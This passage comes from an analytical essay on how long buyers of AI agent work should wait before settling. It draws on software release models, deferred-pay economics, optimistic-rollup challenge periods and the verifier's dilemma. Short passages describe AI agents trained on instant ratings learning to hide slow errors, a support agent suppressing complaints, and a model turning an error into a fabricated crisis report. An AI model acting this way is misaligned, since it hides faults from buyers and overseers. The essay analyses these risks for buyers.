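Nagaraju and Fiondella then looked at what would happen if the manager waited for the same answer several times in a row. After 20 more steps, the cost was about 1.05 times the minimum. At the 42nd step, or 51,000 units, it was about 1.003 times the minimum. They found the 42nd step by looking back over the complete record, so another project can't rely on that number. The general lesson, not to stop at the first favourable calculation, still seems sound. The cost hardly changed between 51,000 and 79,397 units, so a buyer needs to avoid stopping much too early but doesn't need to find the exact best day.

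The test covers one data set and one curve, and even a fit to all the data missed the minimum by 4 percent. It also assumes that the 397 recorded faults were the only ones, which Nagaraju and Fiondella acknowledge is unlikely. Faults that surfaced after the record ended would have counted against every release date, so the test can't show how well the rule works for errors that surface last.

When L is uncertain, it is usually better to assume a larger loss, as long as waiting is cheap. In the worked example with quick errors, a buyer who guesses twice the true L waits 23 days and pays 7 percent more than necessary, while one who guesses half the true L waits nine days and pays 12 percent more. A buyer who mistakes quick errors for slow ones sets no window and pays almost double. *Optimal Software Development*, a model of how programmers should divide their time between writing code and debugging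 it, reaches the opposite conclusion for markets with strong competition, where a late release can cost so much that underestimating the cost of errors may be the safer mistake.

Buyers can also revise their guesses as they go. In *A Dynamic Software Release Model*, the team decides after each failure how much longer to test, and it releases the software if that time passes without another failure. If the buyer of the billing module used this approach, a successful challenge would restart the window with a higher p. Raising p from 5 to 20 percent would lengthen the best window for quick errors from 16 days to 30.

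### Discovery rates that change

When a system has enough bugs with different failure rates, the discovery rate keeps falling. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, by Brady, Anderson and Ball, starts from an old finding about IBM's mainframe operating systems that after t tests, the chance that the next one fails is roughly k/t, where k is a constant. The paper shows that bugs with many different constant rates together produce this pattern. If all the bugs had the same rate, failures would disappear much faster. The bugs left after t tests are mostly those that need about t tests or more to show up.

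If people find k/T errors a day, the window should end when L·k/T = h, so

T* = kL/h.

Under the k/t pattern, the best length is proportional to the loss, so doubling L doubles the window. At a constant rate of 0.1, doubling L adds seven days, whatever the window's length. For example, if k = 0.005, each tenfold increase in time reveals another 23 percent of the module's possible errors, and the best window is five days, or ten if the loss is twice as large. The formula with a constant b would give a buyer with a lot at stake too short a window.

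Brady and colleagues also found in their own work that a team testing a program quickly reaches diminishing returns, but a different tester often finds important bugs soon after taking over. They recommend that different testers work in parallel. For a challenge window, this suggests that adding a second challenger with different habits helps more than giving the first another fortnight.

The discovery rate can also rise over time. People may need time to learn how a program works, or an error may appear only during an event such as a monthly billing run. A buyer who compared costs and gains day by day would then stop too early, because the first days gain almost nothing. The buyer has to compare total costs and gains over whole windows instead. If the first monthly run, on day 30, would reveal 80 percent of errors, waiting for it costs $600 and avoids an expected loss of $800. Waiting for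 a quarterly run on day 90 would cost $1,800, which is more than any window on this module can save.

### Losses that grow with time

The most serious objection to short windows for slow errors is that the formula assumes L, the cost of an error found after settlement, is the same whether the error is found the next day or three years later. That is reasonable for a fault like the double charge, which does no harm until a customer runs into it and complains, but wrong for an error that does damage every day without anyone noticing, such as a tax rate slightly too low on every invoice.

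Suppose such an error costs d dollars a day from the moment the company switches the module on until someone finds it. At a constant discovery rate, that takes 1/b days on average, so the avoidable loss is d/b. Putting this into the formula gives

T* = (1/b) ln(pd/h).

The rate b no longer appears inside the logarithm, so slow discovery doesn't shrink the window to zero. If d is $2,000, the quick errors have the same L as before, $20,000, and the same best window of 16 days. But the slow errors now have an L of $2 million and a best window of 1,609 days, or more than four years.

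Waiting four years for a billing module is impractical. If the company planned to replace the module after three years anyway, the sensible conclusion is never to switch it on, because three years of use would bring an expected loss of about $67,000, while doing without it for that time would cost $21,900. Before giving up on the module, the company could look for a check aimed at this kind of error. Comparing total tax charged with total tax owed at the end of each month would raise b and cost far less than waiting.

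Repairs may also get more expensive over time, because other code comes to depend on the faulty part. *Optimal software release policies under increasing error correction cost* (1989) models this with a correction cost that rises during both testing and use. If the cost rises as fast before settlement as after it, waiting has no advantage in this respect. A window prevents the rise only if people don't build on the work until the window closes.

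### Harm that nobody can undo

T* grows slowly as L increases. With quick errors, raising L from $20,000 to $20 million lengthens the best window from 16 days to 85. After 85 days, the chance that a hidden error remains is one in 100,000, so the expected loss is still $200. The expected loss at the best window is h/b, however large L is.

That makes sense for a company that can afford the occasional $20 million loss and accepts thousands of pieces of work. A company that would go bankrupt can't average its bad result with its good ones, and someone whose medical records leak gets nothing back from the company's savings elsewhere. In such cases it is more sensible to set the largest acceptable chance of a hidden error, ε, and wait until the chance has fallen to that level:

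T = (1/b) ln(p/ε).

For a chance of one in a million, the window must be 108 days for the quick errors and about 30 years for the slow ones. With slow errors, the buyer must therefore either find a much better check or refuse the work. Awasthi and Chaudhary note that the 1980 rule can also lead to refusal. When a fault after release would cost too much compared with the program's usefulness, the rule puts the best release date at the end of the program's life, so nobody ever uses it.

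Provisional use doesn't solve the problem here, so the module has to stay switched off, or run only on copies of customer accounts, until the chance of an error is acceptable.

### Deadlines

Holding costs are rarely the same every day. Suppose the company has to start billing on day 10, and each day after that costs $200 instead of $20. On day 10, another day of waiting would avoid $37 of expected loss. That is more than $20 but less than $200, so the window should end on day 10, and moderate changes in p, L or b would not change this. Under the original $20 daily cost, waiting from day 10 to day 16 saves only $46 overall, so a one-off penalty of more than $46 for waiting past day 10 would also make day 10 the best time to stop.

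The company may be able to avoid the jump by switching the module on at the deadline and holding back only the money. That works for billing errors it can refund, but not for a bank transfer, which has to go out on the day.

Deadlines also affect the work itself. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) recounts a case described by Robert Austin of Harvard Business School, in which developers hurrying to install software in a new factory took a shortcut that shut the plant. If a deadline leads to shortcuts, p goes up when the buyer has the least time to wait. Leaving the window out of the delivery schedule makes this worse, because the review then takes time away from the work.

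### Agents that respond to the window

So far we have assumed that errors are accidents whose timing doesn't depend on the length of the window. But an operator that knows the window lasts 16 days can save money by spending less on checks whose failures take longer than that to show. Varas (2018), in *Managerial Short-Termism, Turnover Policy, and the Dynamics of Incentives*, studies a manager who can finish a project sooner by lowering its quality in ways the employer can't fully see. The employer responds by making pay depend on long-term results.

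An AI agent can end up doing the same without planning to cheat. Developers often train AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and people usually rate them straight away. *RLHS* (2025) tested this with AI systems that advise people. Ratings at the end of a conversation often misrepresented how useful the advice was, and training on them made the systems behave worse for users. Training worked better when raters had the benefit of hindsight. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes the same point about any AI output whose consequences are delayed. If buyers' approval at delivery shapes an agent's training, the errors that survive will tend to be ones buyers don't notice at delivery. Buyers will then have fewer quick errors to catch and more slow ones, which will shorten the best window under the cost formula.

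That formula leaves out deterrence. A window can be worth having even if it catches few errors, because the operator takes more care when its money is at risk. Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi (2009), in *Optimal Securitization with Moral Hazard*, calculate how long a window has to be to deter carelessness. In their model, a lender screens borrowers carefully or carelessly, then sells the mortgages to investors who can't tell which. The best contract pays the lender once, after a waiting period, and only if no borrower has defaulted by then. With realistic figures, the wait is about a year, although the mortgages last much longer.

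Applied to AI work, the length of their waiting period is

ln((g + s)/g) / (N(r1 − r0)).

Here g is the operator's expected profit when it takes care, s is the cost of taking care, and N is the number of jobs the buyer judges together. Faults surface at a rate of r1 per job in careless work and r0 in careful work. Suppose care costs $200 on a module that brings in $400 of profit when done with care, r1 is 0.004 a day, and r0 is 0.001 a day. The wait for a single module is 135 days. If the buyer judges ten such modules together, the profit and the cost of care are both ten times as large, and the wait is 13.5 days.

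Barely 1 percent of the faults in careful work come to light in those two weeks, so the window is almost useless for catching errors. It still encourages care because a careless operator has a 58 percent chance of getting paid, compared with 87 percent for a careful one. The careful operator loses the fee for all ten modules 13 percent of the time through bad luck, and it will charge more to compensate.

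The formula works only if careless work fails more often from the start. If the operator skips only the checks whose failures appear a year later, r1 and r0 are the same during the first year, and a wait of less than a year can't separate good work from bad. In *Only time will tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2017) conclude more generally that when the worker has few better options elsewhere, the employer should hold back pay for as long as information about the work grows faster than the cost of delay. Workers with better offers should be paid sooner, because higher pay provides part of their incentive.

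In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2021), the same economists study delays imposed by regulators. Britain requires banks to defer bonuses for three to seven years and allows them to claw bonuses back for seven to ten. The paper models a bank whose shareholders want risky bets because they expect the government to bail the bank out. In their model, a moderate deferral period reliably reduces risk only if the bankers have good offers elsewhere, and a very long one always backfires. The shareholders still want the risk, and they can change salaries or the size of bonuses to get it.

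A marketplace that required year-long windows could have the same problem when other people bear the cost of errors. If a company gains more from a quick launch than it loses from wrong bills, it could pay the operator a larger fee, or pay part of the fee outside the marketplace, and the module would go live just as fast.

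## The seven-day wait on rollups: time to respond, not time to discover

The cost formula assumes that anyone who finds an error can report it straight away, which may not be possible on an optimistic rollup. People who watch a rollup can spot a false claim within hours, but users wait about a week to withdraw their money because an attacker might keep the challenge from getting through.

### How an optimistic rollup works

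Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger kept by thousands of computers that all check every transaction. This makes it slow and expensive to use. It adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds. A rollup processes transactions on its own computers, then posts a compressed record of them to Ethereum and, at intervals, a claim about what every account holds afterwards. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025), the three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held over $30 billion in February 2025.

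"Optimistic" means that a claim stands unless somebody contests it. Suppose Alice wants to withdraw $1,000 from Arbitrum. A smart contract on Ethereum holds her money and pays her once a claim that includes her withdrawal becomes final. If a false claim became final, whoever posted it could withdraw everyone else's money. According to Arbitrum's documentation, someone posts a claim about once an hour, and others then have about seven days to dispute it. Whoever posts claims has to deposit 3,600 ether, worth about $9 million in October 2024.

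A challenger can stop this with a fraud proof, which shows that the claim doesn't follow from the recorded transactions. Repeating the whole computation on Ethereum would defeat the purpose of a rollup, so the two sides narrow down their disagreement. They split the computation in half, find the half where their results diverge, and split that half again. About 70 moves are enough to find one wrong step among 10^21. Ethereum then carries out that step, and the side that got it wrong loses its deposit.

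Finding a false claim is much easier than finding a fault in a billing module, because the record of transactions is public and the same transactions always produce the same balances. Arbitrum's *BoLD* explains that only one history is correct for anyone who runs the standard software. Arbitrum's nodes, the computers that follow the rollup, check every claim by default. If the chance that everybody had missed a false claim halved every hour, it would be one in 17 million after a day, so the other six days would add almost nothing to the chance of finding it.

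Recomputing can't reveal a mistake in the standard software, because everyone who runs it gets the same wrong answer. A week is not long enough to find such latent errors reliably. L2BEAT's *Stages update* mentions that Optimism ran into a bug in its fraud-proof system on 16 August 2024, 67 days after launching it.

### Where the seven days come from

The seven-day wait is older than today's rollups. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, used it in *Minimal Viable Plasma*, an earlier scheme for moving transactions off Ethereum. He explained only that it left "ample time" to challenge a withdrawal.

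The seven-day wait gives Ethereum's community time to react if attackers gain control of the network and block fraud proofs, according to L2BEAT, an organisation that rates the security of rollups. Many people assume instead that rollups need the week to get through the 70 moves of a dispute, and conclude that a dispute with fewer moves could have a much shorter wait. L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, published in early 2025, calls this the biggest misconception about challenge periods.

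Ethereum's validators, who propose and approve new blocks, each deposit money as a stake, and their votes count in proportion to it. In soft censorship, block builders leave a transaction out, but this fails as soon as one of them includes it. In strong censorship, attackers with a majority of the stake get the network to discard any block that contains the transaction. Felten (2023), in *Reducing challenge times in rollups*, gives their ability to do this repeatedly as the main reason for the seven-day wait.

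A majority attack can't take money out of an ordinary Ethereum account, because nobody can move it without the owner's signature. On a rollup it can, because a blocked fraud proof lets a false claim become final. L2BEAT divides the week as follows:

- On the first day, people notice that validators are censoring transactions.
- Over the next five days, the community agrees on a fork, a new version of Ethereum that confiscates the attackers' stake, then writes the software and switches to it.
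- On the last day, the challenger plays out the dispute on the repaired network.

The evidence for five days is thin. *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows* (Buterin, 2025) points to Ethereum's fastest emergency fork, which took six days in 2016. A reader of L2BEAT's post replied that the fork over the DAO, a hacked investment fund, took nearly a month. Buterin also notes that honest validators could push the censors out without new rules by refusing to build on their blocks. That would be quicker, although he expects the fight to be chaotic. L2BEAT concedes that, as far as it knows, nobody has worked out the response in detail. If the attackers still had a majority after the fork, they could start censoring again when the challenger had only a day left.

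### Chess clocks

The two sides of a dispute take turns, so with a single timer an attacker could win by delaying its own moves until time ran out. Most rollups therefore use chess clocks. Each side's clock runs only during its turn, and a side whose clock runs out loses.

Under Optimism's *Fault proofs reference*, each side in a dispute has 3.5 days in total to make its moves. If a move would leave the opponent with less than three hours, the system tops up the opponent's clock to three hours, or to six if the next move needs a long computation. A challenger who can't get a single move through for 3.5 days loses the dispute. The result takes effect after another 3.5 days, during which a guardian can reject it if it is wrong. In a majority attack that took six days to defeat, Optimism's users would depend on the guardian acting on the last day.

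Arbitrum allows about seven days to open a dispute and up to seven more to settle it, so a last-minute challenge can extend the wait to 14 days. The delay affects everyone withdrawing money at the time, not just the person whose claim is in dispute.

Chess clocks don't help when an attacker delays the challenger's moves on their way to the blockchain. In L2BEAT's example, the honest side has to make 35 moves on a seven-day clock. An attacker who delays each move by about five hours uses up the whole clock, and no single delay looks like a blockade. The plan for a fork works only if people recognise this pattern within a day.

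L2BEAT also calculated how long a challenger needs if attackers can only censor softly, assuming that 99 percent of blocks leave out the challenger's moves. As with billing errors that surface at renewals, the chance that at least one of n blocks includes a move is 1 − 0.99^n, which reaches 99.99 percent after 917 blocks, or about three hours. L2BEAT multiplies those three hours by 35 moves and gets about 4.5 days.

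That is far more than the challenger needs, because it assumes extremely bad luck on every move. The average wait is 100 blocks, or 20 minutes, and a chess clock lets the challenger use time saved on one move for another. If each block's chance of having a censoring builder is independent of the others, 21 hours is enough for all 35 moves in 99.99 percent of cases. The challenger also needs time to calculate the moves. According to one reply to L2BEAT's post, this takes under three hours for the slowest move and usually under five minutes for the others.

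Another reply suggests separate time limits for opening a challenge and for finishing it. Hardly anyone disputes an honest claim, so ordinary withdrawals depend only on the first limit. A rollup could shorten that limit and still allow a full week for the rare dispute.

### Bribing validators to leave a transaction out

Attackers can also pay for soft censorship. Berger and colleagues, three of whom work for Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, model this as a bidding contest. In each block, the defender offers a tip for including its next move. The attacker sees the offer and can keep the move out by paying at least as much. Whoever wins the block pays its own bid, and the loser keeps its money. The model has four quantities:

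- T is the number of blocks in the challenge period. It is a count of blocks, not a length in days.
- N is the number of moves the defender has to get into blocks.
- A is the attacker's budget.
- D is the defender's budget.

The attacker can force a win if and only if

A ≥ D(T − N + 1)/N.

Otherwise the defender can force a win by offering D/N in every block. The attacker can let N − 1 moves through and still win, but it has to pay at least D/N in each of the other T − N + 1 blocks. An attacker with that much money can match every offer up to D/N and let higher ones through, because the defender can't afford N offers above D/N. For example, with ten blocks, two moves and $100, the defender offers $50 per block, and the attacker needs nine times $50, or $450.

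For Arbitrum, Berger and colleagues assume a one-week period of about 50,000 blocks, 60 moves, and an attacker willing to spend the $10 billion it could steal. The attacker has to outspend the defender by 832 to 1, so a defender with about $12 million is safe. With a one-day period of 7,200 blocks, the ratio falls to 119 to 1 and the defender needs $84 million. The table applies the formula to periods of other lengths.

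| Challenge period | Blocks | Budget needed to get 60 moves through | Budget needed to get one move through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 300 | $2.5 billion | $33 million |
| 1 day | 7,200 | $84 million | $1.4 million |
| 5 days | 36,000 | $17 million | $280,000 |
| 7 days | 50,400 | $12 million | $200,000 |

The last column matters if a single successful move extends the period to seven days, as L2BEAT's *Cont*, a discussion paper from late 2025, supposes. One reader of Buterin's post objected that the attacker could let that move through and spend its money on blocking the rest. Even then, the defender would need about $13 million: $1.4 million for the first move within a day and $11.7 million for the other 59 within the following week. This is close to the cost of defending a fixed seven-day period and far less than the $84 million needed for a fixed one-day period. The defender has to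 be ready to lose this money, because tips, unlike deposits, are not refunded after a dispute.

Real conditions would change these figures in both directions. About 2 percent of validators use default software that picks the transactions with the highest fees. To keep a move out of their blocks, the attacker has to fill each block with better-paying transactions, at about 60 times the defender's tip. Berger and colleagues calculate that this cuts the budget the defender needs from $12 million to $5.6 million. FOCIL, a proposed change to Ethereum, would let a committee of validators propose transactions for each block, which could bring that budget below $1 million.

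On the other hand, an attacker can start several disputes at once, forcing the defender to make more moves. The attacker may also have more to gain than the money on the rollup, for instance by betting on a fall in ether's price. FOCIL may help less than it does in the model, since an attacker could pay a validator to produce no block at all. The model also assumes that the defender's offers reach the people who build blocks.

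### The price of a week's delay

In October 2024, Arbitrum estimated that delaying all $3.4 billion then on the rollup by one extra week would cost $3.27 million, based on 5 percent annual interest. Most users avoid the wait by going to a liquidity provider, such as a relayer on Across, which pays them immediately for a fee and waits the week in their place.

A participant from Across replied to Buterin's post that when much more money is leaving a rollup than entering it, say $10 million more, providers charge 2 percent or more to lock up their funds for seven days. The participant expected them to charge about 0.25 percent for a one-day wait and 0.02 percent for an hour.

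A week's interest at 8 percent a year is 0.15 percent, so most of that 2 percent charge must be for something else. Providers with all their money locked up can't take new business for a week, and they don't know how much business they will miss. An AI agent operator who is short of capital has the same problem. At 2 percent a week, the holding cost on the billing module's locked $3,000 would rise from 66 cents to $8.57 a day, and the best window for quick errors under provisional use would fall from 31 days to less than six.

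Another provider, at Sprinter, expected a one-day wait to lower fees by only 20 to 30 percent. Competition has already made margins thin, with revenue usually between 0.005 and 0.1 percent of a transfer, and providers can move their money through a centralised exchange in about 20 minutes. This provider thought only a wait of a few hours would make a big difference. Both accounts can be right, because the 2 percent charge applies when money is flowing in one direction and few providers are willing to help.

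### From seven days to five

In August 2025, The Defiant's *Ethereum's Buterin Presses for Faster L2 Withdrawals to Curb Bridge Reliance* reported that Buterin wanted withdrawals to take less than an hour. On 1 October, the L2 Interop Working Group (2025), a regular call among Ethereum developers, discussed cutting the challenge period to one day. Buterin's post followed in early November.

He proposed one to two days for rollups at Stage 1 and seven for those at Stage 2. The stages come from L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, which ranks rollups by how much users have to trust the people in charge. At Stage 1, a security council of at least eight members can override the system if 75 percent of them agree. At Stage 2, the council may step in only for errors that the blockchain itself can detect.

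Buterin argues for one day by adding up the worst delays he considers likely. Ethereum's longest failure, in 2016, lasted about 12 hours. If it happened again just as the only challenger woke from eight hours' sleep, the challenger would lose 20 hours and still have four left. Buterin leaves a majority attack out of this calculation. He accepts that risk at Stage 1 because a hacker who gained control of 75 percent of the council could steal the money anyway, and he regards the two events as similarly extreme.

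He also says one day is too short for a newcomer to check the software thoroughly enough to risk 3,600 ether on it, and might be too short for six of eight council members to respond to a bug. For such cases he would let any one council member extend the wait to seven days or longer.

Some commenters objected that rollups would have less reason to move to Stage 2, where they would have to lengthen the wait again or pay for more expensive proofs. Others feared that one successful theft would damage trust in all rollups, and one of them suggested a compromise of two days, which would save five days instead of six at much lower risk. Another commenter doubted that seven days offered much protection, because the community might not fork Ethereum to save a rollup holding only $20 million, and attackers could bet on a fall in ether's price before they started.

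Edward Felten of Offchain Labs, a co-author of the bidding model, raised an objection that is harder to answer. According to notes of a call on 3 December (L2 Interop Working Group, 2025), he argued that the length of the period depends on how soon an honest person can get a transaction onto Ethereum against a determined attacker, and that nobody had analysed this properly. Besides bribery, an attacker could flood the challenger's internet connection, push the transaction out of the lists where it waits for a block, or combine these methods. Felten thought it might be impossible to guarantee a place in a block within 24 hours at any price.

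On 30 April 2026, L2BEAT lowered its minimum wait for Stage 1 rollups from seven days to five and left Stage 2 at seven. Its *Stage 1 update* allows one day for a bidding contest and four days for network failures. It calculates that a $14 million tip gets a transaction through within a day against an attacker who spends $100 billion. The four days are eight times as long as the 12-hour failure in Buterin's post.

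Adding the two periods partly meets Felten's demand, because a challenger could lose four days to a network attack and still have a day to outbid the attacker. But L2BEAT doesn't derive the factor of eight from any analysis of network attacks, and the $14 million pays for only one transaction. The defender would need $840 million to get 60 moves through in one day against the same attacker.

The change allowed Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain to shorten their waits and keep their Stage 1 rating. Arbitrum's wait had already fallen to six days and eight hours by accident. Arbitrum's *Customizable challenge period* gives the default as 45,818 blocks, which is about a week at 13 seconds per block, but Ethereum's blocks have taken 12 seconds since it changed how it selects validators. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* describes a cut from seven days to five for claims backed by one proof,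 while claims backed by two different kinds of proof still wait one day. L2BEAT's *Methodology & Framework*, an index of its rule discussions, shows no further change to the minimum up to October 2026.

### What AI work can borrow

Buyers of AI work also need time to respond after they find an error. Suppose the billing company's engineers notice the double charge on the last afternoon of a 30-day window. They still have to reproduce it, gather the evidence and file a claim. The company could agree with the operator that a brief notice before the deadline blocks settlement and gives the engineers another week to prove the error. A small deposit would discourage unfounded notices.

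The company can add up possible delays as Buterin does. If only one engineer understands the module, the company might allow for a two-week holiday, three days when the marketplace is offline and two days to reproduce the fault, a total of 19 days. With the module switched off at $20 a day, adding 19 days to the window would cost $380, most of the $478 that the best window for quick errors saves. Having a colleague who can send the notice would make more sense. With the module in provisional use, the 19 days would cost only about $12 in interest.

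Chess clocks would be useful whenever the buyer needs something from the operator, such as the agent's logs. The buyer's clock should stop until the operator supplies it, because otherwise a slow operator benefits from its own delay.

Buyers should also consider who could block a complaint. An AI agent that sorts the billing company's support email might misfile messages about double charges, by mistake or because its training rewarded it for keeping complaints low. The company needs a way to report errors that doesn't pass through the agent or its operator. The bidding model is somewhat reassuring, because the buyer needs to get only one notice through and an attacker would have to keep blocking it for the whole window.

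Buyers of AI work usually lack an easy, exact way to recompute the result. If the company gave the agent the same billing job again, it would probably get different code, and the difference wouldn't show which version was wrong. Two correct modules may share hardly any lines, so somebody has to judge the work against the contract. Even a perfect judge of past bills couldn't recompute a renewal that hasn't happened yet. Some parts of the job have exact answers, such as whether the module passes a given set of tests or whether last month's invoices add up. For those, the buyer may need only a few hours to check, plus enough time to respond.

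So a buyer has no good reason to copy the seven days. Six of them allow time to detect a majority attack on Ethereum and organise a fork, and are unrelated to how quickly anyone finds faults in code. A week might well be enough to respond to the renewal fault, but it would end long before anyone discovered the fault.

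## What silence proves, and when evidence can shorten the wait

When a challenge window closes without an objection, the work may be sound, the challengers may have missed an error, or nobody may have looked. If nobody looked, the silence is not evidence that the work is sound.

Let q be the chance that a competent challenger examines the work and reports any error they find. A challenger who looks finds an existing error before the window closes with probability F(T), so the chance that the work is wrong and nobody objects is p(1 − qF(T)). If challengers never object to sound work, the chance that nobody objects at all is 1 − pqF(T). Dividing one by the other gives the chance that unchallenged work is still wrong:

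p(1 − qF(T)) / (1 − pqF(T)).

In the worked example for the billing module, the chance of a serious error, p, is 5 percent, and the best window for quick errors is 16 days, long enough to find 80 percent of them. If a competent challenger is certain to look, silence lowers p to about 1.0 percent. If there is only a one in four chance that anyone looks, silence lowers it to 4.0 percent.

| Chance that a competent challenger looks (q) | Still wrong after 2 days of silence | After 16 days | After an unlimited wait |
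|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Waiting 16 days with q at 50 percent avoids more loss than waiting forever with q at 25 percent. A low q also shortens the best window, because each day of waiting avoids only q times the loss it would avoid if q were 100 percent. The best length is (1/b) ln(qpLb/h), which is 2.2 days when q is 25 percent. When q is below 20 percent, no window is worthwhile.

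Track records have the same weakness. If q is 25 percent, an agent has a 37 percent chance of finishing a hundred jobs without a single challenge, even though about five contain serious errors. If someone competent checked every job, that chance would be under 2 percent. So a marketplace can't infer much from a clean record unless it knows how many of the jobs anyone checked.

The people who notice an error may not know they can object. *Contestability Bindings for Authorized Agent Actions* (Pinto, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, gives the example of Alice, whose account an AI agent suspends. If she can read the instructions for contesting the suspension only after logging in to that account, her silence isn't consent. Pinto would start the objection window at an event others can verify, such as the delivery of a notice, and wouldn't let the platform shorten the window merely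 by stating a date. Similarly, subscribers whom the billing module charges twice see the error first, but they aren't party to the contract, so their complaints count only if the company passes them on.

### The verifier's dilemma

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) coined the term "verifier's dilemma" for a problem facing blockchain miners, who compete to add the next block of transactions. Teutsch and Reitwießner explain in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017) that the miner who adds a transaction earns a fee, while all the others are supposed to check it unpaid. Miners who check carefully fall behind in the race, but those who skip the check may build on an invalid block and lose the reward. Teutsch and Reitwießner attribute a July 2015 split in the Bitcoin network to this dilemma.

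*opML* (2024), a design for running AI models under a challenge window, states the condition for checking to pay. If a check costs c, catching an error earns a reward R, and letting one through costs the checker L, then checking pays only when the chance of an error is above

c/(R + L).

A stranger who inspects the billing module can win at most the $1,000 bond and loses nothing if an error slips through. At p = 5 percent, an inspection is worth at most $50 to the stranger, even if it is certain to find any error. It is worth about $1,000 to the buyer, who would lose $20,000 if an error slipped through. If a better agent brings p down to 0.5 percent, those amounts fall to $5 and $100. People therefore check less as agents improve, and the errors that remain are less likely to be caught by someone looking for them.

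Someone who cheats on purpose can exploit this by cheating just rarely enough that nobody bothers to check. A larger bond doesn't necessarily help, because it makes each act of cheating riskier, so occasional checks are enough to deter it and checkers check less often. They will still tolerate cheating at a rate of c/(R + L), which falls only if their own reward rises or their costs fall.

Some rollup participants have a financial reason to check claims. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) mentions liquidity providers, who lose their own money if they pay out on a false claim. But it adds that constant checking may still not be worth the computing costs, whatever the chance of an attack. Landis (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*.

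### Paying people to look

Checkers who are paid a flat fee can collect it without checking, and those who are paid only for finding errors earn nothing when there are none. Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, TrueBit, therefore plants errors for checkers to find. About once in a thousand tasks, it instructs the worker to submit a wrong answer, and a checker who reports it wins a jackpot. Checkers can't tell which answers are deliberately wrong, so they have a reason to examine them all.

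The jackpot has to pay for all the checks that find nothing. If checking a billing module costs $500, the jackpot must be about $500,000. Teutsch and Reitwießner expect verification to cost between 5 and 50 times as much as the task itself. They also call the planted errors the system's "Achilles' heel", because such large prizes attract people who want to win without checking anything. For example, a worker who knows that an error was planted could tip off a friend.

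A company that orders many modules could plant errors far more often and pay a modest bonus for each one a reviewer finds. This would also measure how good the reviewer is. Someone who finds 12 of 20 planted errors probably misses at least 40 percent of the real ones, and likely more, because the company can plant only errors it has thought of, and latent errors are often ones nobody thought of. The company also has to remove every planted error before the module charges a customer.

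In *Looking for Attention*, Lee (2025) proposes random attention tests for the people who check a rollup. Each claim about account balances comes with a fingerprint, a short number calculated from two others. The rollup's contract occasionally picks a checker, who must submit those two numbers in time or pay a penalty. Anyone who has recomputed the balances already has them. In Lee's model, penalties under $1,000 and tests in fewer than 1 percent of periods are enough to keep every checker attentive and every claim honest.

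The model assumes that checkers are rational, that they all face the same costs, and that their answers get through on Ethereum. A lazy checker might also get the two numbers from someone who did the work, including the person who posted the claim. Code has no such fingerprint. The buyer can ask a reviewer to predict what the module will charge an invented customer, but the reviewer can find out by running the module without reading it.

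On Ethereum's research forum, a developer who goes by SilentCicero suggested treating a checker's silence as a reason to wait rather than as approval. Every registered checker would report about every 13 minutes that the latest claims were correct. If all of them did, the claims would become final at once. A missing report would extend the window, up to the usual seven days, so a checker could stop a false claim even if an attacker blocked its messages.

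This lets any one checker delay everyone for a week. SilentCicero would punish that by taking part of the checker's deposit. Reports also cost money, about $26,000 a year for a checker who sends one every hour, and they show a briber whom to pay. For the billing module, the parties could agree to settle after three days if an engineer and an outside auditor both approve the code, and after 30 days otherwise. But people can approve code without reading it, so this rule works best with planted errors.

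Many systems give a successful challenger part of the loser's bond. The rollup Base gives the challenger all of it, but according to L2BEAT's *Base Chain* the bond is only 0.05 ether, or about $125 at the October 2024 price. That is too little to pay anyone to keep watch, and Base runs its own challenger.

The operator can also offer a finder more than the reward to keep quiet. Suppose a stranger finds the double charge while the $2,000 fee and the $1,000 bond are still locked, and the rules promise the finder half of the bond. If the operator paid $1,000 for silence, the stranger would get twice the official reward and the operator would save $2,000. Sharma (2026) proposes two defences in *PACT*, a draft standard for contracts between AI agents. Everyone who finds the error independently gets the full reward, so bribing them all is expensive. The buyer can also challenge its own contract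 and recover its money, so it won't accept a bribe smaller than the refund. Sharma concedes that a determined seller can still buy the silence of a single finder. Paying every finder in full also tempts one person to file under several names.

### When every automated check passes

Automated tests cost little to run and can be repeated often, but they offer only a limited way out of the dilemma. A passing test is evidence only about the errors it can detect. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied this in a personal assistant built on language models, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. The assistant had 4,286 unit tests, which each check a small piece of code, and 827 further checks on its setup.

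Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 failures that raised no usable alarm. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. People found about 70 percent of them by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow summary or a missing report. The automated checks kept passing during most of the failures.

In one case, an error message got into the notes that a language model was supposed to summarise. The model turned it into a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent this to its owner as a routine digest. A well-written report about a crisis that never happened is harder to spot than an error message because it looks like finished work.

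The checks themselves also failed silently. For months, 67 of them ran an empty piece of code and passed every time. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught and seeing the check pass. In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking both the backups to an external drive and the tools Wu used to investigate. The tools returned nothing, which the records listed as normal.

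Wu then reviewed 15 of the failures. The checks in place beforehand could not have prevented any of them and would have given partial warning of two. Checks Wu added afterwards would stop 13 from happening again. Tests like these are good at preventing repeats of old errors, but a buyer who treats them as a competent challenger will overestimate q for new errors.

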